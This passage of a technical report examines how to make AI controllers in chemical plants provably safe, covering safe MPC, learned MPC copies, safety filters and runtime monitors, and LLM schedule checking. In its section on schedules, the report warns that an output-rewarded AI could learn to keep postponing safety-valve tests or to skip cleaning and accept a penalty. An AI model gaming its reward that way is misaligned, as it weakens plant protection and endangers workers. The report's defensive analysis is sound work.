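Panagiotis Christofides and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, have tried to give MPC a larger role in safety. *Operational Safety of Chemical Processes via Safe Model Predictive Control*, by Albalawi, Durand and Christofides, starts with a backup controller and a Lyapunov function that falls whenever the backup is running. The MPC's first action must reduce this function at least as fast as the backup would. The backup's own action always meets this condition, so the MPC always has at least one option.

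In the example tank, the function could be x² and the backup could be u = 0.3x. The backup multiplies the deviation by 0.9 at each step, so x² falls by 19%. The MPC can apply any action that lowers x² by at least 19%.

Albalawi and colleagues also add a unit that can direct the controller to move the plant into a smaller region, for example when equipment seems more likely to fail. The MPC is then meant to move the plant there faster than the backup would. If the backup cannot bring the plant into the new region, the guarantee weakens. The MPC problem may have no solution if entering the region is a hard requirement. Making the requirement soft ensures a solution, but the plant may never reach the region. Alarms and relief valves stay in place and work independently of the MPC.

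These regions have to be level sets, meaning all the states in which the Lyapunov function is below some value, but real safety limits can have much less convenient shapes. *Safe Model Predictive Control Formulations Ensuring Process Operational Safety* (Albalawi) therefore uses a "Safeness Index", a function that rates how safe each state is and whose value has to stay within a threshold. A team could base this index on a hazard study. *Model Predictive Control with Safety Constraint Embedded in Hazard and Operability Study* (Marques and Alvarez, 2023) similarly links an MPC constraint to a HAZOP.

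A state can have an acceptable index and still be about to leave the safe region. For instance, an index based only on temperature would not account for unreacted feed. Wu, Durand and Christofides (2018), in *Safeness Index-Based Economic Model Predictive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, point out that the optimisation problem may have no solution for such a state. They use two Lyapunov functions, one for the region where the plant is stable and one chosen to exclude the unsafe states. The controller can keep the state where the two regions overlap.

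The disturbances here are random and have no maximum size, so the proof guarantees safety only with a certain probability. Guaranteed-safe AI accepts this kind of bound, as long as the random model doesn't understate the real disturbances.

*Distributed Safeness Index-Based Predictive Control for Enhanced Process Operational Safety* describes a version that divides the calculation among several controllers, with a different guarantee: a proof that the plant always returns to the safe region after leaving it. That may be enough for product quality, or for a limit with a wide margin, but not for the pressure at which a vessel bursts.

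### Results in simulation

*Two Case Studies on the Operational Safety of Chemical Processes* (Garcia, 2021) tested the approach on a simulated flash drum, a vessel that separates a mixture into vapour and liquid. The drum normally ran at 10 bar. Its relief valve opened at 10.5 bar, and the drum could withstand 12 bar. The index combined temperature and pressure, weighting pressure more heavily. At normal temperature, the index reached 7.5 when the relief valve opened, so Garcia set the threshold at 6.

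The vapour outlet, normally half open, then closed partway. When it closed to 45% open, the index stayed below 6. At 35%, the index rose above 6 for a few seconds, and the MPC turned off the heating and kept the relief valve from opening. At 10%, the MPC also turned off the heating, but the pressure still rose past 10.5 bar and the relief valve opened.

The second case was a methanator, a reactor that removes traces of carbon monoxide in an ammonia plant. When the catalyst in an earlier reactor lost 90% of its activity, more carbon monoxide reached the methanator, and its outlet could heat up by more than 80 °C. An ordinary MPC limited the rise to about 30 °C. Adding the index reduced the rise further, but the temperature didn't return to normal.

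These results are encouraging but don't test the guarantees. Garcia used a soft limit and a linear model fitted to simulated data, and the index exceeded its threshold in the drum even when the relief valve stayed shut. For the drum, Garcia also didn't compare the MPC with anything simpler, such as an interlock that turned off the heater at 10.4 bar, which might have done as well. *Operation Safety of Fluid Catalytic Cracking Process Via Model Predictive Control* applies the same approach to refinery units involved in a 2015 accident in Torrance, California, but again in simulation.

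### How good a precedent is MPC?

MPC is probably the closest thing to guaranteed-safe AI that factories already use, but the commercial and academic versions resemble it in different ways. Use of the commercial version shows that plants will pay for explicit models and let a computer act on them. Its weak point is the world model, a linear fit to a few days of tests that doesn't cover everything the plant might do. Robust MPC, the academic version, has a proper world model, with equations and a bound on their error, though someone still has to justify the bound.

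The limits in model predictive control are closer to safety specifications when they are hard. The optimiser weighs soft limits against other goals, so they can't serve as safety specifications.

MPC differs most in its verifier. Mathematicians prove a theorem about a type of controller, and engineers then have to show that their plant meets its conditions. In the commercial products of 1999, simulation replaced this step. But the plans can be useful evidence. Anyone with the model can follow a plan through its N steps, check that it stays within the limits and confirm that it ends in the terminal set. This is much easier than finding the plan, and it doesn't require trusting the optimiser.

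The same check could also let MPC act as a gatekeeper for another controller. Suppose the first tank is at 121 °C and an AI proposes to leave the cooling at its normal setting. The tank would go to 121.2 °C, from which a three-step plan can still reach the terminal set, so the gatekeeper can approve the action. If the AI instead proposes to reduce the cooling as far as possible, the tank would go to 121.5 °C. Full cooling could hold the tank at that temperature but not bring it back down, so the gatekeeper should reject the action, even though the tank would still be half a degree below its limit.

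## Can a learned controller carry the same guarantees?

A neural network can inherit the guarantees of a robust MPC if it copies the MPC's decisions closely enough. So far researchers have demonstrated this on small simulated reactors. The best-known AI controllers in real plants instead learn by trial and error in a simulator, and their safety depends on fixed limits, operators and the plant's existing protection.

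### The network's error as a disturbance

Suppose an MPC would give the tank 0.20 °C of extra cooling in the next step, and a network trained to copy it gives 0.18 °C. The tank ends the step 0.02 °C warmer than it would have under the MPC, just as if the coolant had been slightly too warm. If the network's error never exceeds 0.02 °C, it can be treated as a disturbance of at most 0.02 °C per step, and robust MPC can allow for a disturbance of known maximum size.

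Engineers therefore choose the permitted error first and tighten the MPC's limits to allow for it. They then train the network and show that its error stays within the permitted amount in every state the tank can reach. If it does, the limits hold and the MPC's proof of recursive feasibility also applies to the network.

The allowance reduces the cooling available for control. In the tank where deviations grow by a fifth per step, the MPC can plan at most 0.28 °C of cooling, so that the network's output never requires more than the available 0.3 °C. At worst, the network then delivers only 0.26 °C, which is enough to stop the temperature from rising at up to 121.3 °C, compared with 121.5 °C for an exact controller.

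The usual reason for copying an MPC is speed. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) used a simulated stirred tank whose controller had to act every 0.1 seconds. Solving the MPC problem took 0.71 seconds on average, but their network took 3 milliseconds.

### Testing the copy on random runs

Hertneck and colleagues' tank had two states, temperature and concentration, and was unstable without control. Their MPC tolerated errors of up to 0.0051 in a coolant flow that could range from 0 to 2. They calculated the MPC's coolant flow at 1.6 million states, trained a small network on the results and simulated 34,980 runs from random starting states. A run passed if the network's coolant flow stayed within 0.0051 of the MPC's at every step until the tank reached the terminal set. About 99.87% passed.

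Hoeffding's inequality turns this pass rate into a guarantee. For p independent runs, the chance that the measured pass rate is too high by m or more is at most exp(−2pm²). For a margin of 1% and 99% confidence, this chance has to be at most 0.01, so:

p ≥ ln(100) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 23,000

Hertneck and colleagues used a two-sided version, which also covers a measured rate that is too low and needs about 26,500 runs. With 34,980 runs, their margin was 0.87%, so they could say with 99% confidence that the controller is safe from at least 99% of random starting states.

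The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many states the plant has, which is a great advantage for larger plants. But it rises steeply with the required precision, and a margin of 0.1% takes 2.3 million runs. Hoeffding's inequality also requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare. A random sample of 459 runs would have given the same assurance if all of them had passed, but about 45 of the 34,980 runs failed.

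A failed run isn't necessarily dangerous, because the network can differ from the MPC's decision by more than 0.0051 without breaking a temperature limit. The choice of starting states is a bigger worry, because Hertneck and colleagues drew them uniformly at random and a real plant doesn't start in random states. A recurring fault could always leave the tank in the 1% of states where the controller fails, and the controller would then fail every time without contradicting the guarantee.

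### Building in an error bound

Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, replaced the network with kernel interpolation, which needs no separate tests. Their algorithm, ALKIA-X, divides the range of states into small cubes and calculates the MPC's decision at the corners. Its formula matches the MPC exactly at those points and blends the nearby values in between. The error at a state x satisfies:

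|f(x) − h(x)| ≤ P(x) · √(‖f‖² − ‖h‖²)

Here f is the MPC's decision and h is the copy's. P(x) is zero at the sampled points and grows with distance from them. The norms ‖f‖ and ‖h‖ measure how complicated each function is. Where the bound is too large, ALKIA-X splits the region and takes more samples.

For Hertneck and colleagues' reactor, ALKIA-X needed 1.56 million samples and 10.3 hours to meet the same error limit. The network had taken about 500 hours, though on different hardware. Tokmak and colleagues checked 90,000 states and found that the largest error was about half the limit.

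The weak point of ALKIA-X's guarantee is ‖f‖, which nobody can calculate from a finite number of samples because the MPC's decisions might change sharply between them. ALKIA-X extrapolates it from two sets of samples, and Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may sometimes be too low. Hertneck and colleagues' guarantee covers less but is arguably easier to trust, since random testing needs no assumption about how the MPC behaves between samples.

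### Covering every state with samples

In October 2026, Alsmeier and colleagues returned to neural networks with an argument that uses Lipschitz constants instead of random tests. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input.

Take any state of the plant and the nearest training sample, at a distance r. Between the two, the MPC's decision changes by at most L₁r and the network's by at most L₂r. At the sample itself, the two decisions differ by at most e. The network's error at the original state is therefore at most:

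(L₁ + L₂) · r + e

The simulated reactor has four state variables, all concentrations, and the controller sets the concentration of one feed. The permitted error was 0.05 mol/L, with L₁ = 3.15, L₂ = 3.5 and e = 0.01. Every state therefore needs a sample within (0.05 − 0.01) / 6.65 ≈ 0.006 mol/L, and meeting this requirement took 6.4 million samples.

The network's constant, L₂, is a proper bound, because the training procedure enforces it. The MPC's constant, L₁, is only an estimate from 10,000 points. The network fitted its training data better than required, so by the same formula, the error limit would still hold if L₁ were about 45% higher than the estimate. The proof also requires the nearest sample to lie in the same smooth region of the MPC's decisions. Spacing the samples closely doesn't ensure this by itself, because the decisions can change abruptly where a different limit takes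 effect.

The method is very conservative. In 16,000 decisions on new runs, the largest error was 0.0009 mol/L, nearly 60 times smaller than the permitted error. Allowing for the larger error restricts the MPC. By the ninth step of its plan, the allowance takes up about a quarter of the permitted range of each concentration. The problem is much worse for longer plans. For their 180-step plan, Hertneck and colleagues calculated that an older Lipschitz-based design would have permitted an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, so they used a design in which feedback shrinks the errors.

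The number of samples is a bigger obstacle because it grows exponentially with the number of states. The 6.4 million samples are equivalent to about 50 values for each of the four concentrations (50⁴ is 6.25 million). With the same spacing, six states would need about 16 billion samples (50⁶), and ten would need about 10¹⁷. Solving this MPC problem takes 21 milliseconds on average, so one processor would need about 37 hours to calculate the samples for four states and about ten years for six. Halving the distance between samples multiplies their number by 16 with four states and by 64 with six.

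ALKIA-X has the same difficulty. In a second example, a plasma device with three states, Tokmak and colleagues capped the memory and accepted whatever accuracy resulted, so the resulting copy has no guaranteed error limit.

| | Hertneck and colleagues | Tokmak and colleagues | Alsmeier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| States of the reactor | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Samples of the MPC | 1.6 million | 1.56 million | 6.4 million |
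| Preparation time | About 500 hours | 10.3 hours | About 37 hours for the samples (estimate) |
| Time per decision | 3 ms | 0.044 ms | 0.59 ms |
| Permitted error, as a share of the control range | 0.26% | 0.26% | 10% |
| Errors in tests | Over the limit in 0.13% of runs | Up to half the limit | Up to 1/58 of the limit |
| What could be wrong | Real starting states may differ from the random ones | ‖f‖ may be too low | L₁ may be too low |

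A learned copy of an MPC is no safer than the original, and many reactors don't need the copy's extra speed. Alsmeier and colleagues' controller acts every 30 seconds, and the MPC never took longer than 86 milliseconds to compute an action. Their reactor also runs at constant temperature, so the study doesn't test thermal runaway.

### Correcting a controller's actions

These methods need an MPC to compare the network with. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. It may find good actions that no MPC would choose, so a difference from the MPC isn't necessarily an error.

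A safety filter avoids the comparison by checking each action before it reaches the plant. If the action is unsafe, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe one. In the tank, it would choose the cooling u that minimises

(u − proposed u)²

while keeping the next temperature in a safe range under every disturbance the model allows. A Simplex monitor would hand control to the backup instead.

Suppose disturbances are at most 0.02 °C a step. The safe range can then extend to 121.4 °C, because full cooling from there leads to a deviation of at most 1.2 × 1.4 − 0.3 + 0.02 = 1.4 °C. If the tank is at 121.3 °C and the AI proposes no extra cooling, the deviation could reach 1.58 °C. The filter would apply 0.18 °C of cooling, the smallest amount that keeps the deviation within 1.4 °C. If the AI had proposed 0.25 °C of cooling, the filter would not have changed it.

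Like a Simplex monitor, the filter requires no assumptions about the AI, but it does require a known safe range, a limit on the model's error and an accurate reading of the plant's state. Where the safe range is hard to find, the controller can instead simulate the network's plan and use a fallback from the MPC if the plan would break a limit. Tokmak and colleagues describe a network by Hose and colleagues that uses this method for the same two-state reactor. The network took 4.5 hours to prepare, with about 1,000 processor cores used for the sampling. Its error has no guaranteed limit because the fallback makes one unnecessary.

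A simpler option is to restrict what the AI can change. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), the AI adjusts only the settings of PID loops and an expert-written recipe, within a range the experts consider safe. Engineers can read the result easily, but approving each setting separately isn't enough to prove the system is safe, because a control loop can be stable at every fixed setting and still become unstable if the settings keep changing.

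### Certificates that a network learns

Researchers can also train a second network to serve as a barrier certificate for the controller. A verifier then searches for a state where the certificate's conditions fail. If it finds one, the researchers add that state to the training data, then train and verify again. A certificate that passes is a proof about the modelled plant, regardless of how the network was trained.

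The search can take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tried it on a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with six state variables. Checking a certificate with two layers of eight neurons took 50 seconds. The check of one with eight layers of 16 neurons had not finished after two hours.

A monitor therefore checks the certificate during operation. At each step, it calculates every state the satellite could reach within a set time and tests the certificate only for those states. If the test fails, the monitor can trigger a backup controller. The monitor doesn't need access to the main controller, but it needs a model of the satellite and limits on the commands.

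The monitor's results depend heavily on how far ahead it is set to look. For each of two certificates that hadn't passed the full check, it found violations in only 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead, but in more than half when looking 20 seconds ahead. A violation means that the proof fails somewhere nearby, not that an accident is imminent.

The checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, and the satellite's controller acts every 100 milliseconds, but the monitor's guarantee requires every check to finish in time. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that the backup may act too late if the system is already near the edge of the safe region. In the stirred tank, a 20-second warning would not leave enough time for the unreacted feed to react, so the certificate would have to limit how much of it builds up.

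### AI controllers in real plants

The best-documented deployment is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators of one distillation column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. A reinforcement-learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa now does this. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, gives the company's account in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored.

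The team trained the AI on a simulator built with plant data. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted. In January and February 2022, the AI controlled the valves for 35 days without a manual takeover or any substandard product. Sakura says the AI has now run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

The companies report that the AI cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the joint announcement by ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa (2023), this figure covers only the steam used to hold the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant must be smaller. The companies chose this column because PID control and more advanced methods had not worked well there. That makes manual control a fair baseline, but it also means the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats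 a good MPC.

Safety at Yokkaichi depends on several layers of protection, not on a proof. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limit the AI's actions, the plant's alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch the AI off.

Four years without a dangerous failure are encouraging, but they show with 95% confidence only that the controller has fewer than about 0.75 such failures a year. The stirred tank's protection was based on a rate of 0.1 a year, and demonstrating that rate at the same confidence from experience alone would take 30 years without a failure.

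Yokogawa has since moved on to a larger process, the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, which several coordinated AI agents control (Yokogawa, 2025). The company trained the agents on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant*, gives early vendor figures of 10–15% savings in steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% in electricity. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* adds that a detailed evaluation was still under way and that the agents work through the existing control system so that they can use the plant's safety functions.

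Training on a simulator doesn't always carry over to the plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares an AI with a rule-based controller, first in a 90-day simulation and then for three days on real equipment:

| | Rules, simulated | AI, simulated | Rules, real | AI, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
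| Supply deviation (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

The AI did better on all three measures in simulation but worse on all three in reality, even though the researchers had calibrated the simulator. The real test lasted only three days, so the small differences in cost and efficiency may mean little, but the supply deviation more than tripled, which is harder to dismiss. A safety proof based on that simulator could have been wrong in the same way unless it allowed for an error that large.

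Such controllers may soon be much easier to install. Yokogawa made reinforcement-learning control a standard function of its CENTUM control system in November 2026, according to an AI-written news item, Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026). Honeywell also sells AI for running control rooms, and the petrochemical company Borouge International is a customer (Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026)).

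Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a vendor's announcement from September 2026, describes other AI agents that leave the valves to people. They look for unusual patterns in plant data and help staff find the cause. On a slow process, a language model could in principle propose valve adjustments too. The valves at Yokkaichi needed attention only every 15 minutes, which would leave plenty of time for one to propose an adjustment and for a safety filter to check it.

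ENEOS Materials already has much of what such a filter needs: a simulator of the column, limits on the AI's actions and a conventional control system to fall back on. To turn these into a guarantee, engineers would have to bound the simulator's error and prove that the fallback can take over safely from every state the AI could put the column in.

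## Can production schedules be proved feasible, and does safety depend on them?

Proving that a production schedule is feasible often takes only arithmetic, whereas proving that a learned controller keeps a reactor safe requires a model of the reactor's physics. Arithmetic is enough for the schedule because a few numbers, such as how long each batch takes, stand in for the physics. Most scheduling mistakes waste time or money, but a few can endanger the plant.

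A scheduling problem consists of jobs, such as batches or orders, and the machines that process them. Each job has one or more steps in a fixed order, and each step occupies a machine for a known time. A machine usually handles one job at a time, but some resources, such as cooling water, can serve several jobs at once up to a limit. A schedule gives every step a machine and a start time, and it is feasible if it meets all these conditions. Planners usually want the feasible schedule that finishes earliest.

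### Three jobs on two machines

Suppose three jobs each need machine 1 and then machine 2. Job A takes 3 hours on machine 1 and 2 on machine 2, job B takes 1 and 4, and job C takes 2 and 3. If the machines process them in the order B, C, A and start every step as early as possible, the schedule is:

| Job | Machine 1 | Wait | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Hours 0–1 | None | Hours 1–5 |
| C | Hours 1–3 | 2 hours | Hours 5–8 |
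| A | Hours 3–6 | 2 hours | Hours 8–10 |

The last job finishes at hour 10. To check the schedule, a program confirms that the six steps have the right lengths, that each job leaves machine 1 before it starts on machine 2, and that no two jobs overlap on a machine. This takes 13 comparisons. For a thousand jobs it would take about 5,000, which a computer does almost instantly.

Finding a good schedule is much harder, since a thousand jobs have more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible orders. With only two machines, a simple sorting rule finds the best order. But the general job-shop problem, in which jobs take different routes through many machines, is strongly NP-hard (Zhang, Kannan and Zhang 2026, *SLAB*), which means that no known method quickly finds the best schedule for every large problem.

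A company therefore doesn't have to trust whatever wrote the schedule. A language model, a neural network or a human planner can propose one, as long as it passes a check by a small, separate program before the plant uses it. The list of durations and limits is the world model, the checking program is the verifier, and the schedule is its own certificate of feasibility.

This example also has a short proof that no schedule can finish in under 10 hours. Machine 2 has 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 hours of work, and it can't start before hour 1 because every job first needs at least an hour on machine 1.

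### A limit on waiting

Now suppose job C leaves machine 1 as an unstable intermediate that may wait at most one hour. The schedule above breaks this limit because C waits two hours. Starting C at hour 2 instead of hour 1 fixes this. C then leaves machine 1 at hour 4 and waits one hour. A runs on machine 1 from hour 4 to hour 7 and still reaches machine 2 by hour 8. The last job still finishes at hour 10.

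This repair leaves machine 1 idle for an hour while jobs are waiting for it. A scheduler that always starts the next job on the list as soon as a machine is free would start C at hour 1. No later decision could then keep C within its limit, because machine 2 is busy until hour 5. An MPC without a terminal set can similarly reach a state from which it cannot satisfy its constraints. Checking the whole schedule before the first job starts avoids this problem.

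The repaired schedule has no margin, however. If B takes half an hour longer than planned on machine 2, C waits an hour and a half. Starting C at hour 3 would let B overrun by a full hour, and the last job could still finish at hour 10. Any delay to C on machine 1 would then make the whole schedule late, but that risk is worth accepting when the intermediate is dangerous.

To guarantee the limit, the checker has to use the longest time B could take. Even then, if machine 2 breaks down just before C is due to start on it, no schedule can help, so the plant needs another safe way to deal with the intermediate, such as a cooled storage tank.

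### Timed automata for batch plants

Engineers can model such limits with timed automata, which are hybrid automata whose only continuous variables are clocks. When C leaves machine 1, its automaton resets a clock and enters a "waiting" mode, where it can stay only while the clock reads one hour or less. Each machine also has its own automaton, with idle and busy modes, and software combines the job and machine automata into one model. A schedule is a path through this model from the state where no job has started to one where every job has finished. Engineers can use reachability analysis to look for the quickest such path.

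Subbiah, Panek and colleagues (2007), in *Scheduling of Multi-Product Batch Plants Using Reachability Analysis of Timed Automata Models*, tried this on a model of a small plant that makes two products in three reactors. Each reactor had to drain as soon as its batch was ready. The basic search explored 493,167 states in 59 seconds, and the best schedule it found took 98 time units. When the researchers excluded pointless waiting and duplicate paths, the search found an equally short schedule in about a second, after exploring 28,583 states.

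A search using a stricter shortcut, which never let the plant wait if any task could start, found no schedule even though feasible ones existed. A planner who saw only this result might wrongly conclude that the plant couldn't meet its draining rule.

Other researchers have used the model checker Uppaal for similar problems. In *Scheduling Lacquer Production by Reachability Analysis*, Behrmann, Brinksma and colleagues worked on a case from an industrial partner. In *Guided Synthesis of Control Programs for a Batch Plant using Uppaal*, Hune, Larsen and Pettersson also generated the programs that run the plant. This removes one source of error, because nobody has to translate the schedule into control code by hand.

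### Proving that no schedule exists

A feasible schedule is easy to check. A claim that no feasible schedule exists, or that none is shorter than the one found, is harder to check because it covers every possible schedule. Proof logging makes such claims checkable. As the solver searches, it records facts that each follow from the problem's constraints or earlier facts, and a separate program checks every step.

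Suppose two batches each need 60 kW of cooling from a 100 kW chiller:

1. The first batch takes 5 hours and must start between hours 2 and 4. Whenever it starts, it is running from hour 4 to hour 7.
2. The second takes 4 hours and must start between hours 3 and 5, so it is always running from hour 5 to hour 7.
3. At hour 5 the two batches therefore need 120 kW, and no feasible schedule exists.

Flippo, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Certification of Constraint Programming Proofs*, built a checker that accepts this kind of reasoning and proved the checker correct. It has about 8,700 lines of code, compared with 63,000 for the solver and the software that completes its proofs, and users need to trust only the 200 or so lines that define the problem. On 161 problems from a solver competition, with a limit of 20 minutes each, the team produced 27 proofs, and the checker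 accepted them all. Checking usually took less time than producing the proof, though in one case it took ten times as long.

Proofs of optimality may therefore be unavailable for many large plants. This hardly matters for safety, because a schedule can be safe without being the shortest. A false claim that no schedule satisfies every limit is more dangerous, because it gives managers a reason to relax one. They should probably ask for a checked proof before relaxing a limit that protects people.

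### How often do AI schedulers break the rules?

Language models break them often when they write schedules without a solver. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, gave 13 models 1,132 problems in ordinary language, including nurse rosters and university timetables, and tested every answer with a separate checker. On average, only 15.2% of the schedules were feasible. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 55.9%, but its results varied greatly with the type of problem:

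| Problem | Difficulty | Feasible, GPT-5.5 | Feasible, average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop, one job at a time on each machine | Easy | 96.4% | 14.4% |
| Job shop, one job at a time on each machine | Hard | 100% | 14.5% |
| Project tasks sharing limited resources | Easy | 57% | 10.9% |
| Project tasks sharing limited resources | Hard | 4% | 0.3% |

The low scores on shared resources matter for safety, because reactors that share a chiller pose the same kind of problem. On 470 problems, the share of GPT-5.5's answers that were feasible fell from 84.0% to 61.5% when the researchers changed the names, phrasing and order of the constraints without changing the mathematics. Stronger models released since would probably do better.

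A solver helps some models but not all. In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) had models write solver code for 300 job-shop and project scheduling problems. Claude Opus 4.6's share of feasible schedules rose from 4.7% to 56.7%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 57.0% to 53.3%. Only 5% of GPT-5.5's runs failed outright. The rest of its unsuccessful runs produced either no schedule or one that broke the rules of the original problem. A solver can satisfy only the constraints in the code, so if the model leaves one out, even a perfect proof log would be about the wrong problem.

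Restricting what the model can write may reduce such mistakes. Sharma and Sharma designed a small scheduling language with seven kinds of statement, such as "this task comes before that one". With it, the much smaller model Qwen 3.5 27B produced feasible schedules for 55.3% of the problems, compared with 21.7% when it wrote ordinary solver code.

Two other studies measured success more strictly, so their failures include feasible schedules that weren't good enough:

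- **Planning from business files:** Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ORAgentBench*, gave AI agents 107 tasks from manufacturing, transport and other fields. The best agent, using GPT-5.4, passed 35.5%. Across all agents, 54.8% of failures came from the modelling, for example from rules that an agent had missed or encoded wrongly.
- **Models of industrial schedules:** Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, used six problems, including a bottling line where capping must follow filling without a wait. A single request to a language model gave a correct script 14.8% of the time. A team of agents that could look up the solver's documentation raised this to 59.3%. On the four simpler problems, the models usually formulated the mathematics correctly and made their mistakes in the code.

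Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues also rejected any result that was better than a proven bound. This check is useful because a schedule that beats the bound must break a rule. In the three-job example, it would rule out any schedule that finished in nine hours.

Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning can avoid some violations by design. Zhang and colleagues studied factories that make room-sized building modules, where concrete has to cure for 24 to 48 hours before the next step. Earlier learned schedulers ignored this wait, so their plans were infeasible. Delaying the steps made the plans feasible, but they took 42% to 133% longer than the schedules the same networks produced when the simulation included the wait. The improved scheduler's schedules were also 2.2% to 8.1% shorter than those from a standard rule that starts the shortest step first.

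Delaying the next step always fixes a violation of a minimum wait, such as curing time, but it worsens a violation of a maximum wait, such as the time an unstable intermediate can be held. Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't cover maximum waits.

*Harmonizing Real-Time Constraints and Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a scheduler in which a language model writes new rules for choosing the next job. The system tests each rule in simulation before using it in the factory. Checking each resulting schedule would still be worthwhile because the simulation may leave out some disturbances.

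If the checker is sound, a high failure rate is mainly an inconvenience, because the plant rejects any infeasible schedule and asks for another or uses a conventional solver. But the checker's rules, like the requirements for a PLC program, have to come from the plant's engineers, not the AI.

### What can a bad schedule endanger?

*R-ConstraintBench* (2025), another test of language models, warns that small scheduling lapses can grow into cost, safety and service risks. In a factory, the usual result is a late order, an idle machine or a spoiled batch. The exceptions involve limits that exist for safety:

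| Safety concern | Scheduling mistake | Rule for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable intermediate | The material waits until it decomposes or heats itself | Maximum waiting time |
| Shared cooling | Two reactors need full cooling at the same time | Total demand within the chiller's capacity |
| Shared relief system | Too many reactors are in a hazardous step if a power cut makes them all vent | Maximum number of reactors in that step |
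| Incompatible materials | A tank receives a chemical that reacts with the previous contents | Forbidden sequences |
| Cleaning | A batch starts before anyone has removed the residue | Compulsory cleaning step |
| Maintenance | A test of a shut-off valve keeps moving to a later date | Latest date for each test |

Other layers of protection should catch some of these mistakes. If two reactors overload the chiller, for example, their high-temperature trips should close the feeds. But a schedule can also weaken those layers. An overloaded relief system may fail for every reactor connected to it, and testing a valve late makes the trip that relies on it less reliable.

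Suppose the stirred tank's shut-off valve gets stuck 0.008 times a year on average, and nobody notices until the next test. With yearly tests, the average probability that the valve is stuck when needed is about 0.008 × 1 / 2 = 0.004, which is within the tank's limit of 0.005 if the rest of the shutdown system is reliable enough. If planners postpone the test by a year to fit in more batches, the average rises to about 0.008, above the limit. Production goes up and nothing seems wrong, so an AI rewarded only for output could learn to postpone the test every time.

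Safety limits in a schedule need to be hard constraints. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems for safe reinforcement learning, includes a batch plant with a "sanitization penalty" for reusing equipment. The penalty is reasonable if it represents the cost of cleaning that always happens. If a scheduler could skip the cleaning and incur the penalty instead, it would score better by using a dirty tank whenever an order was valuable enough.

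### A good first use or a weak test?

Scheduling is a promising first use of guaranteed-safe AI. The checker is small, most mistakes do little damage, and a person can review the schedule before it is used. Feedback is also fast compared with most industrial control, since a plant may produce a new schedule every day or week. HASH chose supply chains over process control for similar practical reasons. Better schedules are also worth money, which gives companies a reason to let an AI propose them.

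The same features make scheduling a weak test. Factories can already check schedules and use conventional solvers, so a success would show little about whether anyone can guarantee a reactor's behaviour. The difficult science is in measuring the numbers the checker uses. For example, someone has to measure how fast C's intermediate decomposes before the checker can apply a one-hour limit. If the storage tank is warmer than the laboratory sample was, the checker could approve a dangerous wait.

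A more demanding trial would use a batch plant whose reactors share a chiller. The checker would need an upper bound on the cooling each batch could require at each stage, even if the batch reacts faster than expected. Engineers would have to derive that bound from the heat balance and show that it holds for the real reactors.

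## Can a factory's digital twin serve as the world model?

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular plant or machine, updated with data from it, so it is an obvious source for the equations and limits that a safety proof needs. Most twins aren't suitable as they stand, because they predict what the plant will probably do, and a proof has to cover everything it might do. Engineers can measure how far the plant strays from the predictions, but the result applies only to conditions like those in the data.

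### What counts as a digital twin?

According to *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), a report by the US National Academies, a digital twin imitates the structure and behaviour of a real system, takes in new data from it, makes predictions and informs decisions. Information has to flow both ways, so a simulation that nobody updates is not a digital twin. The term emerged at NASA around 2010, but the idea is older. *The Digital Twin Landscape*, a chapter of the same report, notes that model predictive control (MPC) also combines a model with live data in a feedback loop.

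Manufacturing has its own standard for digital twins, ISO 23247. The first part, ISO's *Automation systems and integration* (2021), covers twins of people, equipment, materials, processes, facilities, environments, products and documents. It groups its requirements under 15 headings, such as accuracy, synchronisation and simulation. Uncertainty isn't one of them, though a verifier depends on it. In March 2026 ISO put a fifth part, on linking twins across a product's life, to a final vote.

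Not every part of a twin makes predictions. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates the information model, which stores descriptive data, from the simulation model, which predicts. Simulation models come in several kinds, suited to different questions:

| Kind | What it contains | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
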